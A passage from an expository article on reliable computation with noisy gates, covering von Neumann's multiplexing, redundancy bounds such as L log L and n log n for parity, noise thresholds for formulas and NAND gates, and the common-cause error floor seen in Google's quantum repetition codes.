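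The normal distribution is a good approximation for 1,000 lines but a poor one for 100, so Han and Jonker counted the possible outcomes exactly. The makers of PRISM, a program that calculates the behaviour of random systems, later found a mistake in Han and Jonker's model of the shuffle. As PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing* explains, a shuffle uses each line exactly once, but Han and Jonker had in effect drawn each gate's inputs afresh from the whole bundle, so the same line could be used repeatedly. The two models agree for very large bundles but differ for small ones. With perfect gates and two bundles of 100 lines that are each 90 per cent on, the standard deviation of the output is 0.9 lines with a true shuffle and 3.9 lines with independent draws. Han and Jonker therefore probably overestimated how much their small bundles fluctuate.

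Von Neumann thought that the number of parts multiplexing requires was "not necessarily unreasonable" for nerve tissue. He noted that nerves are bundles of fibres and that pools of neurons might act as restoring stages. But he doubted that brains follow his plan closely, because multiplexing copies a fixed logical design and the nervous system seemed to him more flexible. Nerves also seem to signal quantities by the density of their pulses.

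According to McCulloch, von Neumann was also unhappy with the number of neurons required. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch worked through the case of neurons that err once in 200 operations. Each step needs 5,000 neurons to compute and two more ranks of 5,000 to restore the signal, and the bundle then errs about once in a million operations. McCulloch estimated that at this rate a person would make about one mistake in each function every quarter of an hour.

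McCulloch put much of the blame on von Neumann's use of two-input gates. Real neurons have many inputs, so each neuron could receive every line of each bundle and correct errors while it computes. He credited his colleague Leo Verbeek with showing that ten neurons per rank would then match the reliability of 5,000. That comparison assumes that a neuron with many inputs fails no more often than one with two, which is generous if each extra connection can also fail.

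*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) uses the same idea in a design for a self-copying machine made of idealised neurons. Every unit adds up all r copies of each input, so the correct copies outvote a single wrong one in the next layer, and the machine needs no separate restoring stage. Keeping r copies multiplies the number of units by r and the number of connections by r². With three copies, the machine has about 126,000 units and 680,000 connections.

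## How much redundancy is needed

Multiplexing can protect a computation of any length, but longer computations need larger bundles. Von Neumann's construction implies how fast this redundancy grows, and later theorems show when a better design could avoid that growth.

### The L log L upper bound

If each of L gates fails with probability ε, the network gives a wrong answer with probability at most Lε, because a wrong answer requires at least one gate to fail. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, calls this bound crude. When ε is 0.5 per cent, the bound is useless for any network of 200 gates or more, because it is at least 1. It becomes useful after multiplexing, because the designer can make each multiplexed gate as reliable as necessary.

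If the whole computation may fail with probability δ, von Neumann's recipe allows each of the L multiplexed gates to malfunction with probability δ/L. For large bundles the malfunction probability falls roughly as e^(−N/C), where C is a constant that depends on the gate error and the design. Setting the two equal gives the bundle size:

N = C ln(L/δ).

Each of the L original gates becomes 3N gates, so the reliable network has about 3C · L ln(L/δ) gates. For a fixed allowed failure probability δ, the network's size grows as L log L, and the redundancy factor grows only as log L. If a machine uses its gates repeatedly, the number of gate operations replaces L inside the logarithm.

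Von Neumann's approximate formula in *Probabilistic Logics* implies that C is about 505 for gates with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. Doubling the length of a computation therefore adds about 350 lines to each bundle. For his computer with 2,500 tubes, the rule gives a bundle of 15,300 lines, slightly more than the 14,000 he read from his table, because it leaves out a factor of 6.4/√N in his formula.

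Tan and Chuang (2023), in *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design*, calculated the constant numerically for a similar unit of NAND gates. They found that, at the same gate error, each tenfold reduction in malfunctions takes about 1,360 more lines, so C is about 590. If all the output lines had separate inputs, 642 more would be enough. But each input line feeds several gates, so the errors of different output lines are partly dependent, which roughly doubles the bundle size.

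### Wiring that works for every pattern of errors

Von Neumann's argument for this growth rate had a gap, because his formulas assume random shuffles and he never proved that any fixed wiring pattern would work as well. After a few stages, the positions of the wrong lines depend on the earlier wiring, so wrong lines might feed into the same gates in the next stage.

Pippenger therefore calls the L log L argument heuristic. He credits the first rigorous proof to Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov, who published it in 1977. Pippenger's *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) replaced the random shuffle with a definite wiring pattern.

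A wiring pattern that works is called an expander. In an expander, the branches of any small set of lines spread over many different gates. For example, a restoring stage might split each line into five branches and feed them to majority gates with five inputs. A gate gets a wrong majority only if at least three of its inputs are wrong. If 1,000 lines are wrong, 5,000 branches carry an error. With bad wiring, these branches could arrive three to a gate and give 1,666 gates a wrong majority, so the number of wrong lines would grow.

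Now suppose that the branches of any 1,000 lines always reach at least 3,500 different gates. If B gates receive three or more wrong inputs, those gates use up at least 3B of the wrong branches. The other gates that the branches reach, at least 3,500 − B of them, use up at least one branch each. There are only 5,000 wrong branches, so

3B + (3,500 − B) ≤ 5,000,

and B is at most 750. The stage has removed at least a quarter of the errors, wherever the 1,000 wrong lines were.

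A random wiring pattern has this property with high probability for all sets of lines up to a small, fixed share of the bundle. The guarantee depends only on how many lines are wrong, so it holds however earlier stages influenced their positions. The only random events left in the proof are the new gate failures at each stage, which are independent by assumption. The probability that far more than εN of the N gates fail therefore falls exponentially with N. A fixed number of restoring layers after each computing layer then keeps the share of wrong lines small, and dividing δ among the L units gives L log L as before.

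Simple proofs that hold for every set of wrong lines require much better gates than von Neumann's calculation does. At the other extreme, Tan and Chuang describe a wiring pattern in which every output line depends on the same few input lines. A larger bundle then doesn't reduce the error at all, although each gate does the same job as in a good design.

### Why some functions need the extra gates

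In a second 1977 paper, Dobrushin and Ortyukov claimed that for some functions, no design can remove the logarithm. One of these functions is parity, which is "yes" when an odd number of its n inputs are "yes". Computing it takes only n − 1 perfect gates that each compute the parity of two inputs, but they claimed that a reliable network of noisy gates needs on the order of n log n gates.

The network needs redundancy because it has to read every input, and each reading can go wrong. A two-input gate with an error of 1 per cent behaves exactly like a gate whose input lines each flip with probability 0.5 per cent and which also makes some errors of its own. We can therefore treat part of each gate's error as misreading. If the network reads an input r times and each reading is wrong with probability q, all r readings are wrong with probability q^r. The network then receives the signals it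 would have received from the opposite input, and nothing later in the network can recover the lost value.

If a network computes the parity of a million inputs and each reading of an input is wrong 1 per cent of the time, three readings of the same input are all wrong with probability one in a million. On average, one input per run is therefore misread all three times. The parity is wrong whenever the number of such inputs is odd, which happens 43 per cent of the time. With a fourth reading, some input is misread all four times in only about one run in a hundred, so the answer is wrong about 1 per cent of the time. Each further hundredfold increase in the number of inputs requires one more reading of every input to keep the error rate at that level.

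### A faulty proof and its repair

In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991), Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found two mistakes in Dobrushin and Ortyukov's proof, both concerning the event that exactly one input is lost. Dobrushin and Ortyukov inferred that if this event is rare, the network must read each input many times, but the event is also rare when the network usually loses many inputs. For example, if 100 inputs are each lost with probability 10 per cent, the network usually loses about ten, and the chance of losing exactly one is about 0.03 per cent.

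They also assumed that if an outcome is likely when A happens and likely when B happens, it is likely when exactly one of them happens. This fails when A and B are both very likely and the outcome is that both happen. That outcome is likely given either event, but impossible if exactly one happens.

Pippenger and colleagues doubted that small changes could save the argument, and gave a new proof for parity alone. They kept the idea of treating gate errors as misreadings and then reasoned as follows:

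1. Let each input be "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Compare the network with an ideal decoder that sees all the readings and makes no errors of its own. The network cannot be right more often than the decoder.
2. The decoder's best method is to guess each input by a majority vote of its readings and output the parity of the guesses. If the network reads input i a total of rᵢ times, the guess for that input is wrong with probability at least q^(rᵢ).
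3. The output is wrong when an odd number of guesses are wrong. Each guess that is wrong with probability p multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2p, just as each cycle of the memory loop multiplied it by 1 − 2ε.
4. If the output may be wrong with probability at most δ, the product of all the factors 1 − 2q^(rᵢ) must be at least 1 − 2δ. With r as the average number of readings, that product is at most exp(−2nq^r).

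Rearranging the last step gives

r ≥ [ln(2n) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2δ))] / ln(1/q).

For a million inputs, a 1 per cent chance of error in each reading and an allowed failure probability of 1 per cent, the numerator is 18.4 and the denominator 4.6. This gives a bound of 4.0 readings per input, as in the rough calculation. If the 1 per cent is instead the error probability of a whole gate, only part of it counts as misreading, and the bound falls to 3.5 readings per input for two-input gates and 3.2 for three-input gates.

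The bound is not tight, because it counts an input as lost only when every reading is wrong, whereas a majority vote fails when most of them are. With a million inputs and a perfect voter, nine readings of each input still leave the parity wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, so the decoder needs slightly more than nine readings per input on average to bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

Both figures grow as log n, but the theorem is of little help in estimating how many gates a circuit of a particular size needs. With a million inputs and a gate error rate of 1 per cent, 3.5 readings per input imply at least 1.7 million two-input gates, compared with one million if the gates were perfect. Von Neumann's bundles would multiply the number of gates by tens of thousands. The proof shows that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable for parity, but leaves open whether its constant has to be anywhere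 near as large as in von Neumann's construction.

### Functions that depend on many single inputs

The original claim covered any function with high sensitivity, including parity. For a given set of input values, some number of inputs would each change the output if flipped alone. The sensitivity s is the largest such number over all sets of values. The OR of n inputs has sensitivity n, because when all of them are "no", flipping any one changes the output.

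Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved that a function with sensitivity s needs on the order of s log s noisy gates. Gál, in *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*, explains how to repair Dobrushin and Ortyukov's strategy. At the input values where the function is most sensitive, flipping any one of s inputs changes the correct answer. For each of these inputs, some pattern of misreadings makes the network receive the same signals as if that input had been flipped. For a suitably chosen pattern, the network then gives the answer for the flipped input, which is wrong, with probability at least 1 − δ.

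Gál then considered the event that at least one such pattern occurs, instead of exactly one. The patterns for different inputs are independent, and she proved that when at least one occurs, the network is wrong with probability at least (1 − √δ)². If the network may be wrong only 1 per cent of the time (δ = 0.01), this probability is at least 81 per cent, so the chance that any pattern occurs can be at most 1.2 per cent. With a million sensitive inputs and a reading error of 1 per cent, this requires an average of 3.95 readings per input, almost the same as for parity.

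The theorem covers every non-constant function whose answer depends only on how many inputs are "yes", such as majority. It also holds if s counts separate groups of inputs, where flipping every input in a group changes the answer.

The result depends on the circuit's wiring being fixed. Gál contrasts circuits with noisy decision trees, which read one input at a time, with each reading determining which input to read next. For some functions that need the logarithmic factor in a circuit, a decision tree needs only a constant factor. A tree can reread the inputs that look doubtful, whereas a circuit's designer has to decide in advance how often to read each one.

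The bound also requires the inputs to arrive as single, unprotected values. *Bounds on Reliable Boolean Function Computation with Noisy Gates* (Wang, 2011) gives an example in which four input bits arrive with three check bits. Changing one of the four changes at least three of the seven lines, so misreading a single line no longer makes one valid input look like another. The bound therefore applies to the first step of a computation, where the network reads raw data, not to later steps that work on bundles. Wang adds that encoding the inputs is itself a computation, so the gates it uses should be included in the total.

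### Almost all functions need only a constant factor

In the same 1985 paper, Pippenger proved that almost all functions need at most a constant times as many noisy gates as perfect gates. "Almost all" means that if we pick a function of n inputs at random, the probability that the result holds approaches 1 as n grows.

This does not contradict the lower bound, because typical functions of n inputs need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates even when the gates are perfect. For 30 inputs, 2ⁿ/n is about 36 million, so the 150 readings needed to read each input five times are a negligible addition. Parity of 30 inputs needs only 29 perfect gates, so the same 150 readings are a large addition.

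A lookup table shows one way such a large network can avoid needing on the order of L log L components. Suppose a circuit stores the function's answer for each combination of 20 inputs and finds the right one with a tree of selectors. The selectors at the bottom choose between pairs of stored answers according to the first input, those above choose between the results according to the second, and so on. The tree has 1,048,575 selectors, but for any combination of inputs the answer passes through only 20 of them, one at each level, so errors in the others have no effect.

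The designer can therefore divide the allowed failure δ among 20 levels instead of a million selectors. Suppose the bottom level is allowed half of δ, the next a quarter, and so on upwards. Each halving adds about 350 lines to a bundle with gates like von Neumann's, but each level also has half as many selectors as the one below. The average bundle in the whole tree is only about 350 lines larger than the bundles at the bottom, however many inputs the function has. A parity network doesn't allow this saving, because an error in any gate changes the answer.

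A table like this has about 2ⁿ selectors, still n times more than a typical function needs. Gál reports that Pippenger's construction achieves the right order of size, 2ⁿ/n, for any function of n inputs. The engineer Dietmar Uhlig later showed that the redundancy needed for almost all functions approaches zero as the gate error does.

These results have little bearing on the circuits that people build. A typical function of 100 inputs would need about 10²⁸ gates, so every 100-input function that anyone computes in practice is an exception. Pippenger found specific functions that need only a constant factor of redundancy, but other specific functions, such as parity and majority, need a logarithmic factor.

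It is generally very hard to determine exactly how many noisy gates a useful function needs. Gál listed as an open problem whether any explicitly described function of n inputs needs more than order n log n noisy gates. A proof that some function does would also prove that it needs more than order n perfect gates, because by the L log L upper bound, a function that needs only order n perfect gates never needs more than order n log n noisy ones. When Gál wrote, nobody had proved that any explicit function needs more than order n perfect gates.

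The growth rates do not depend on the choice of parts. Using a slightly different fault model, Pippenger proved in *Invariance of Complexity Measures for Networks with Unreliable Gates* (1989) that changing the gate type, the gate error or the allowed failure changes the network's size by at most a constant factor, as long as the gate error stays within the limits for that gate type. *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits* (2025) still gave the L log L rate for general circuits.

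### When redundancy is cheaper than better parts

The constants matter more to an engineer than the growth rate, because the engineer could buy better gates instead of adding redundancy. Tan and Chuang estimate that a modern transistor logic gate makes about three errors in 10²¹ operations. By their figures, matching this error rate with gates that err 0.5 per cent of the time would take bundles of about 28,000 lines, or 84,000 gates for each original one.

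Whether redundancy is worthwhile depends on how fast the resources needed for a single gate grow as its error rate falls. At very low error rates, redundancy needs resources proportional to log(1/error). Tan and Chuang show that in this range redundancy takes fewer resources than using a better gate if the resources for a single gate grow faster than log(1/error), and more if they grow more slowly.

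In their simplest model, the resources a gate needs are proportional to the strength of its signal, and an error occurs when random noise reverses the signal. If the noise follows a normal distribution, making the signal about 3.6 times as strong reduces a gate's error probability from 0.5 per cent to three in 10²¹. This takes far fewer resources than using 84,000 gates, which helps to explain why ordinary computers do not use von Neumann's bundles.

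Large disturbances are much more common in some environments. Tan and Chuang cite an experiment on chips under heavy alpha radiation, where reducing the error rate tenfold took about 2.5 times the resources per gate. If that relation held at all error rates, bundles of gates with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would need fewer resources than improving the gates themselves for targets below about one error in 10¹⁴ operations.

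Tan and Chuang also point out that researchers have concentrated on bundles that repeat one message, and have paid little attention to other error-correcting codes. A different code might need fewer lines for the same reliability. But their method requires a restoring stage of fixed depth, which limits it to codes in which each gate can correct errors using only a few lines. For other codes, the restoring stage might have to become deeper as the bundle grows, which would cancel some of the saving.

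## How much noise the parts may have

Von Neumann found that triplication stops working at a gate error of 0.73 per cent and bundles of NAND gates at 1.07 per cent, but a better design might tolerate more noise. The noise threshold is the gate error at which every possible design fails. To find it, mathematicians had to prove results that hold for every network that can be built from a given type of gate.

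### Information fades along a path

Pippenger gave the first such proof in his 1988 paper on formulas. He showed that formulas of k-input gates cannot compute reliably once ε reaches

1/2 − 1/(2k),

which is 25 per cent for two-input gates and 33.3 per cent for three-input gates. The idea is that every noisy gate destroys some information, so an input that has to pass through many gates has almost no influence on the answer.

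A gate with error ε behaves exactly like one that works perfectly with probability 1 − 2ε and otherwise gives a random output, because a random output is right half the time. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, credit this description to Tomás Feder. It leads to the bound as follows:

1. A gate passes on at most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the information that reaches it. A path through ℓ gates therefore carries at most (1 − 2ε)^ℓ of a bit about the input where it starts.
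2. If k(1 − 2ε) is at most 1, that amount is at most 1/k^ℓ.
3. Each gate has at most k inputs, so the values of 1/k^ℓ for all the paths in the network add up to at most 1.
4. If the answer depends on n inputs, they share this total, and at least one of them gets no more than 1/n. The output therefore carries at most 1/n of a bit about that input.

If the output is wrong with probability at most δ, it must carry at least 1 − h(δ) bits about any input that can change the answer, where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). Even an error rate of 40 per cent requires 0.029 bits. When the noise in the parts exceeds Pippenger's limit, no formula can keep its error rate to 40 per cent or less for a function of 35 or more inputs.

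Feder soon extended the result to circuits, and Evans and Schulman then lowered the limit to 1/2 − 1/(2√k) by showing that a gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information. The information in a weak signal is proportional to the square of the difference between its probability of being right and 1/2, and the gate multiplies that difference by 1 − 2ε. Strong signals lose a larger share of their information. If ε is 1 per cent, a very weak signal can keep 96.0 per cent, but a signal that was certain to be right keeps only 91.9 per cent.

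The same argument shows that noise makes reliable circuits deeper. With three-input gates and ε at 10 per cent, a function of many inputs needs at least 68 per cent more levels than the minimum for perfect gates.

### With three inputs, nothing beats a majority vote

For three-input gates, the improved limit is 21.1 per cent. Von Neumann already knew that majority votes stop working when the noise reaches 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. Hajek and Weller proved that no other three-input gate can tolerate more noise in a formula.

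They fixed every input except one, x, so that the answer still depended on x. They then described each line by the probability that it differs from x when x is "no" and the probability that it differs when x is "yes". Suppose that ε is at least 1/6 and that a gate's input lines follow x no better than lines that are wrong with probability a. Whatever the gate computes, its output then follows x no better than the output of a majority gate whose three inputs are each wrong with probability a.

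If a function depends on more than 81 inputs, at least one of them must pass through five or more three-input gates. At ε = 20 per cent, a signal that starts without errors is wrong 35.4 per cent of the time after five levels of majority gates. Every formula for the function therefore has at least that error rate for some combination of input values. For functions of more than 19,683 inputs, this lower bound is 42.1 per cent, and it approaches one half as the number of inputs grows.

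Hajek and Weller also had to show that formulas can compute every function when ε is below 1/6, despite the errors that computing gates add between votes. At ε = 15 per cent, voting can reduce the error of each line only to 31.1 per cent. If two such lines should both be "yes", even a perfect NAND gate would give the wrong output 52.5 per cent of the time, and further votes would reinforce the wrong value.

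They replaced the NAND gate with a three-input gate called XNAND, which reads one copy of the first message and two copies of the second. XNAND outputs "yes" for four of the eight input combinations, so it is not biased towards either answer. If each line is wrong with probability η, a perfect XNAND gate is wrong with probability η when the two messages agree and 2η(1 − η) when they differ. Both probabilities are below one half whenever η is. When η is 31.1 per cent, the larger is 42.9 per cent, and enough votes can still recover the correct answer.

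Evans and Schulman extended both halves of the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs k. The exact threshold for formulas is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / [k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n.

### What remains open for circuits

Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits tolerate at least as much noise as formulas. The table compares the exact thresholds for formulas with the lowest limit that the information argument gives for circuits.

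| Inputs per gate | Formulas fail from | Circuits certainly fail from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Nobody has proved whether circuits can compute reliably at noise levels between the two figures. The information argument overestimates how much a gate can pass on, because it counts the combined information of all the input lines. Three weak, independent signals together carry three times the information of one. A majority gate makes the probability that the signal is correct only 3/2 times as far from one half, which multiplies the information by 9/4. Solving 3(1 − 2ε)² = 1 gives ε = 21.1 per cent, and replacing the 3 with 9/4 gives exactly 1/6.

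Hajek and Weller's proof avoids this overestimate, but it requires the inputs of each gate to be independent once x is fixed. This is true in a formula but not always in a circuit, where gates can be shared. Sharing seems more likely to hurt than to help, and in 2007 Unger conjectured that circuits of two-input gates have the same threshold as formulas. In *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2020), Shutty, Wootters and Hayden knew of no set of gates for which the two thresholds differ. They still listed 1/2 − 1/(2√k) as the best known limit for circuits, and Sun derived the same limit in 2025. No later result closing the gap has turned up.

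### The exact threshold for NAND gates

Gates with two inputs needed a different method, because a vote between two lines can end in a tie. In 1998 Evans and Pippenger, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the exact threshold for NAND gates. (Hajek and Weller had used the same title.)

Suppose two independent copies of a message feed a NAND gate, and each line is on with probability x. The output is on with probability

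F(x) = (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)x².

Each layer reverses the message, so the message survives many layers only if there are two values of x, one high and one low, that F maps to each other. "Yes" and "no" then remain distinguishable at any depth.

F also has a value x₀ that it leaves unchanged. If the slope of F at x₀ is steeper than −1, each layer moves nearby values further from x₀, and they settle into the high and low values. If the slope is shallower, each layer brings them closer to x₀, and "yes" and "no" become indistinguishable. The threshold is the ε at which the slope is exactly −1:

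1. The slope of F at x₀ is −2(1 − 2ε)x₀. Setting it to −1 gives x₀ = 1/[2(1 − 2ε)].
2. Since F leaves x₀ unchanged, x₀ = (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)x₀². Substituting the value from step 1 gives 1/[2(1 − 2ε)] = (1 − ε) − 1/[4(1 − 2ε)].
3. Multiplying by 4(1 − 2ε) and rearranging gives 4(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) = 3, or 8ε² − 12ε + 1 = 0.
4. The solution below one half is ε = (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86 per cent.

The high and low values move together as ε approaches this threshold:

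| Gate error | Low value | x₀ | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 61.7% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 19.6% | 61.2% | 91.6% |
| 8% | 41.5% | 60.9% | 77.5% |
| 8.86% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

Computing is possible up to the same threshold. The hardest case is a NAND gate with one "yes" input and one "no" input, which should output "yes". At ε = 8 per cent, its output is on 65.0 per cent of the time. This is well below the high value of 77.5 per cent but above x₀, so further pairs of NAND layers raise it to that value.

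The threshold is more than eight times von Neumann's 1.07 per cent, but the two are not directly comparable because his figure was for bundles and a fixed number of restoring layers. Evans and Pippenger therefore applied his error-counting method from the majority-gate construction to formulas of NAND gates, which gave 1.19 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from calculating exact probabilities, which account for errors that cancel out.

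Evans and Pippenger proved that NAND formulas fail above 8.86 per cent noise, but their proof assumed that the inputs are noisy too. Unger removed that condition in 2007. He also proved that formulas fail at exactly the threshold, and that using all 16 two-input gates does not raise it. A gate can sometimes strengthen the signal, so he could not prove this by showing that every gate weakens it. For example, if two lines are each off about 80 per cent of the time, with a difference of 10 percentage points depending on whether x is "yes" or "no", an OR gate with 10 per cent noise increases that difference to 12.8 points. Unger instead weighted each line's signal according to how often the line is off, and showed that the weighted signal shrinks over many levels.

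### When better gates do harm

These constructions assume that every gate fails with probability exactly ε. Hajek and Weller called such gates "reliably unreliable". Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that a network designed for bad two-input gates can work less well if some of the gates are better.

In his theorem, an adversary looks at the formula and sets the error rate of each gate to either zero or α, a fixed value slightly below 8.86 per cent. For some such α, no formula can reliably compute a function that depends on more than a certain number of inputs. Reliable computation is possible if every gate fails at exactly rate α, but it cannot be guaranteed if α is only the maximum error rate.

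Making some gates more reliable can cause errors, because the dividing point x₀ between "yes" and "no" depends on ε. With ε at 8.855 per cent, a line that means "yes" is on 61.4 per cent of the time and one that means "no" is on 60.1 per cent of the time. The dividing point for these gates is between them, at 60.8 per cent. For perfect NAND gates it is 61.8 per cent, which puts both lines on the "no" side. If the next layers are perfect, they turn both messages into "no". This example applies to only one design, whereas Unger's theorem covers every formula.

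Unger did not determine how far below 8.86 per cent α can be, except that it must be above zero. The harm may be limited to gates that are already close to the threshold. Manufacturers can avoid the problem if they can test gates and use only those with similar error rates, but Unger pointed out that chip makers print all the gates at once and cannot easily remove any. He expected the theorem to hold for circuits as well.

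For three-input gates that may fail less often than the stated rate, Hajek and Weller could show only that the threshold lies between 8.4 and 16.7 per cent. The lower figure comes from an earlier analysis by Pippenger that doesn't rely on errors cancelling out.

### Thresholds for other kinds of parts

A noise threshold depends on the set of gates and the fault model. Some designs need only a few reliable gates. In Hajek and Weller's construction, the majority gates need an error rate below 1/6, but *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* points out that the XNAND gates can have any error rate below one half. If the majority gates fail 1 per cent of the time and the XNAND gates 40 per cent, the output of each computing step is wrong about 40.4 per cent of the time. Seven rounds of majority voting then reduce the error rate to 1.1 per cent.

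Shutty and colleagues studied formulas in which the AND gates are noisy but the XOR gates, which output "yes" when their two inputs differ, are perfect. The threshold for the AND gates is exactly 1/6, almost twice the 8.86 per cent for gates that are all equally noisy. A single AND gate is enough to take a majority vote of a, b and c:

((a XOR b) AND (a XOR c)) XOR a.

If b and c both differ from a, the AND gate outputs "yes" and the last XOR reverses a. Otherwise a is already the majority value. Only the AND gate is noisy, so the arrangement fails exactly as often as a majority gate with the same error rate. Shutty and colleagues proved that no other formula of these gates works at an error rate of 1/6 or above.

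The direction of the errors also matters. Under Sun's more general version of the information argument, a gate that errs 1 per cent of the time in each direction passes on at most 96 per cent of the information. The limit is 98 per cent for a gate that turns "no" into "yes" 2 per cent of the time but never makes the opposite mistake.

Lines can also carry more than two values. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, used two-input gates with three values: "yes", "no" and a flag for a suspected error. Their restoring gate outputs the flag if one input is "yes" and the other is "no". If only one input is the flag, the gate outputs the other input. They assumed that an error is equally likely to produce either of the two wrong values, and showed that these gates can compute reliably if ε is below 1/6.

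The calculation is like the one for majority votes. When the signal is very weak, about a third of the lines carry the flag. A perfect restoring gate then multiplies the right value's small lead over the wrong one by 4/3, and noise multiplies it by 1 − 3ε/2. The lead grows only if the product of these factors is greater than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6.

Using more than two values does not always raise the tolerable error. Tan and colleagues showed that for gates with very many inputs, the tolerable error approaches 66.7 per cent with three values and 50 per cent with two. But for three-input gates, their construction is guaranteed to work up to 16.7 per cent with either two or three values, and only up to 13.3 per cent with five and 10.7 per cent with seven.

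## What the proofs assume, and what happens when the assumptions fail

Von Neumann's constructions and the later theorems rest on five premises about how parts fail:

1. Gates fail independently, or at least no gate's chance of failing ever exceeds ε, whatever the rest of the network is doing.
2. The bound ε holds for every combination of inputs.
3. The wiring plan is free of errors.
4. Every line has one correct value at each moment, so a vote can compare copies.
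5. Nobody chooses where the faults fall.

Towards the end of his lectures, von Neumann called a constant error rate ε "an unrealistic assumption". A NAND gate may well fail more often when both inputs are on than when only one is. Its error rate may also drift with time, surroundings and past use, and is likely to differ from one gate to the next. Von Neumann did not attempt a realistic treatment, which would have to find the conditions under which each gate works, keep only those that suit all the gates, and then redo the statistics.

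### Some dependence is harmless

Von Neumann's calculations use full independence, but many of the positive results need less. Suppose a gate fails with probability at most ε even when we know everything else about the network, including which other gates are failing at that moment. The chance that k particular gates all fail is the chance that one fails, times the chance that another fails given that the first did, and so on. Every factor is at most ε, so

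P(all k gates fail) ≤ ε^k.

Under this kind of dependence, the probability that k given gates all fail is at most ε^k, which is the probability for independent gates with an error rate of exactly ε. There are C(N, k) ways to pick k gates out of N, so the chance that k or more fail is at most C(N, k) ε^k. With 10,000 gates and ε at 0.5 per cent, the chance of 200 or more failures is below 10⁻³³. Proofs based on expander wiring need only this bound on the number of failures, because expanders correct any pattern with few enough wrong lines.

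Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, directly assumed that for every set of places and times in the machine, the probability of a fault at all of them is at most p raised to the size of the set.

Von Neumann's own wording, which limits each gate's chance of failing "in any particular state" of the network, is looser than the inequality. A power surge that hits one operation in 200, at random, and makes every gate err at once would arguably satisfy his wording, because each gate would fail 0.5 per cent of the time in every state. Yet the surge would ruin bundles of any size. The inequality excludes it, because 1,000 gates may fail together with probability at most 0.005¹⁰⁰⁰, and the surge makes them do so with probability 0.005.

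The weaker premise somewhat reduces the noise a design can tolerate. Designs that work close to the exact thresholds rely on errors cancelling at a known rate, so better gates sometimes make the results worse, as Unger showed. Impossibility proofs still hold unchanged, because the weaker premise allows independent failures at rate ε.

### Machines that repeat their mistakes

The proofs assume that faults in gates are independent, but errors on lines can depend on each other even when the faults do not. Von Neumann saw a danger in feedback, where a signal returns to the gate it came from, because it is then possible that "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". This happens in his NAND loops unless the designer shuffles their lines.

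A gate that breaks permanently violates even the weaker premise, because after its first failure it fails again with certainty. A few such gates in fixed positions do no harm if the wiring is an expander, but breakages accumulate. Suppose each gate has a 10⁻⁹ chance per operation of breaking permanently, and always gives the wrong output afterwards. After 10⁷ operations about 1 per cent of the gates are broken, which is nearly von Neumann's limit of 1.07 per cent for his NAND design. At one operation every 5 microseconds this takes 50 seconds, and larger bundles don't delay it, so somebody has to replace the machine's broken parts. Gács restricted his own theorems to temporary faults. He remarked that permanent faults may matter more in practice, but that nobody had studied them in the same generality.

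### A floor that more copies cannot lower

A common-cause failure is one event that makes many copies fail together. If such an event occurs with probability c, and v is the chance that the vote goes wrong without it, the total error is

c + (1 − c)v.

Adding copies reduces v but does not change c. Suppose all copies fail together in 0.1 per cent of runs, and in the remaining runs each copy errs independently 1 per cent of the time. A single copy is then wrong in 1.1 per cent of runs. The table compares the true error rate of a vote, taken by a perfect voter, with the rate engineers would predict from that 1.1 per cent if they assumed the copies fail independently.

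| Copies voting | True error | Error predicted from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.130% | 0.036% |
| 5 | 0.101% | 0.0013% |
| 7 | 0.100% | 0.00005% |

Five copies bring the error rate close to 0.1 per cent, and adding more copies cannot bring it below that. The predicted error rate for five copies is too low by a factor of 77. Testing one copy at a time would never reveal the discrepancy, because the shared event looks like any other error unless someone compares the copies run by run.

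Events that spoil a whole bundle at once can be very rare and still cause most of a machine's errors. Von Neumann's computer with 2,500 tubes performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in eight hours, and he allowed one error in that time. If such an event occurs in one operation out of 10¹², the machine makes about 14 errors in eight hours, whether its bundles have 14,000 lines or 14 million.

### The floor in quantum computers

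Google has measured such a floor directly on its quantum processors. These store information in quantum bits, or qubits, which are far less reliable than transistors. A repetition code spreads one bit over a row of qubits and repeatedly checks whether neighbours agree, so it resembles von Neumann's bundle. The code's distance is the number of qubits that carry the bit. The code corrects only one of the two kinds of error that affect qubits, so it is useless for quantum algorithms but good for finding rare faults.

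In *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), Google reported an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per correction cycle with a distance-25 repetition code. High-energy impacts, such as cosmic rays, hit the chip about once every ten seconds and disturbed many qubits at once. Google then redesigned the junctions in its qubits so that impacts did less damage.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports a test of the new chips with a code of distance 29 over 2 × 10¹⁰ cycles. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of 2 in distance divided the error by 8.4. At that rate, going from distance 11 to 29 should have divided it by another 200 million. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle.

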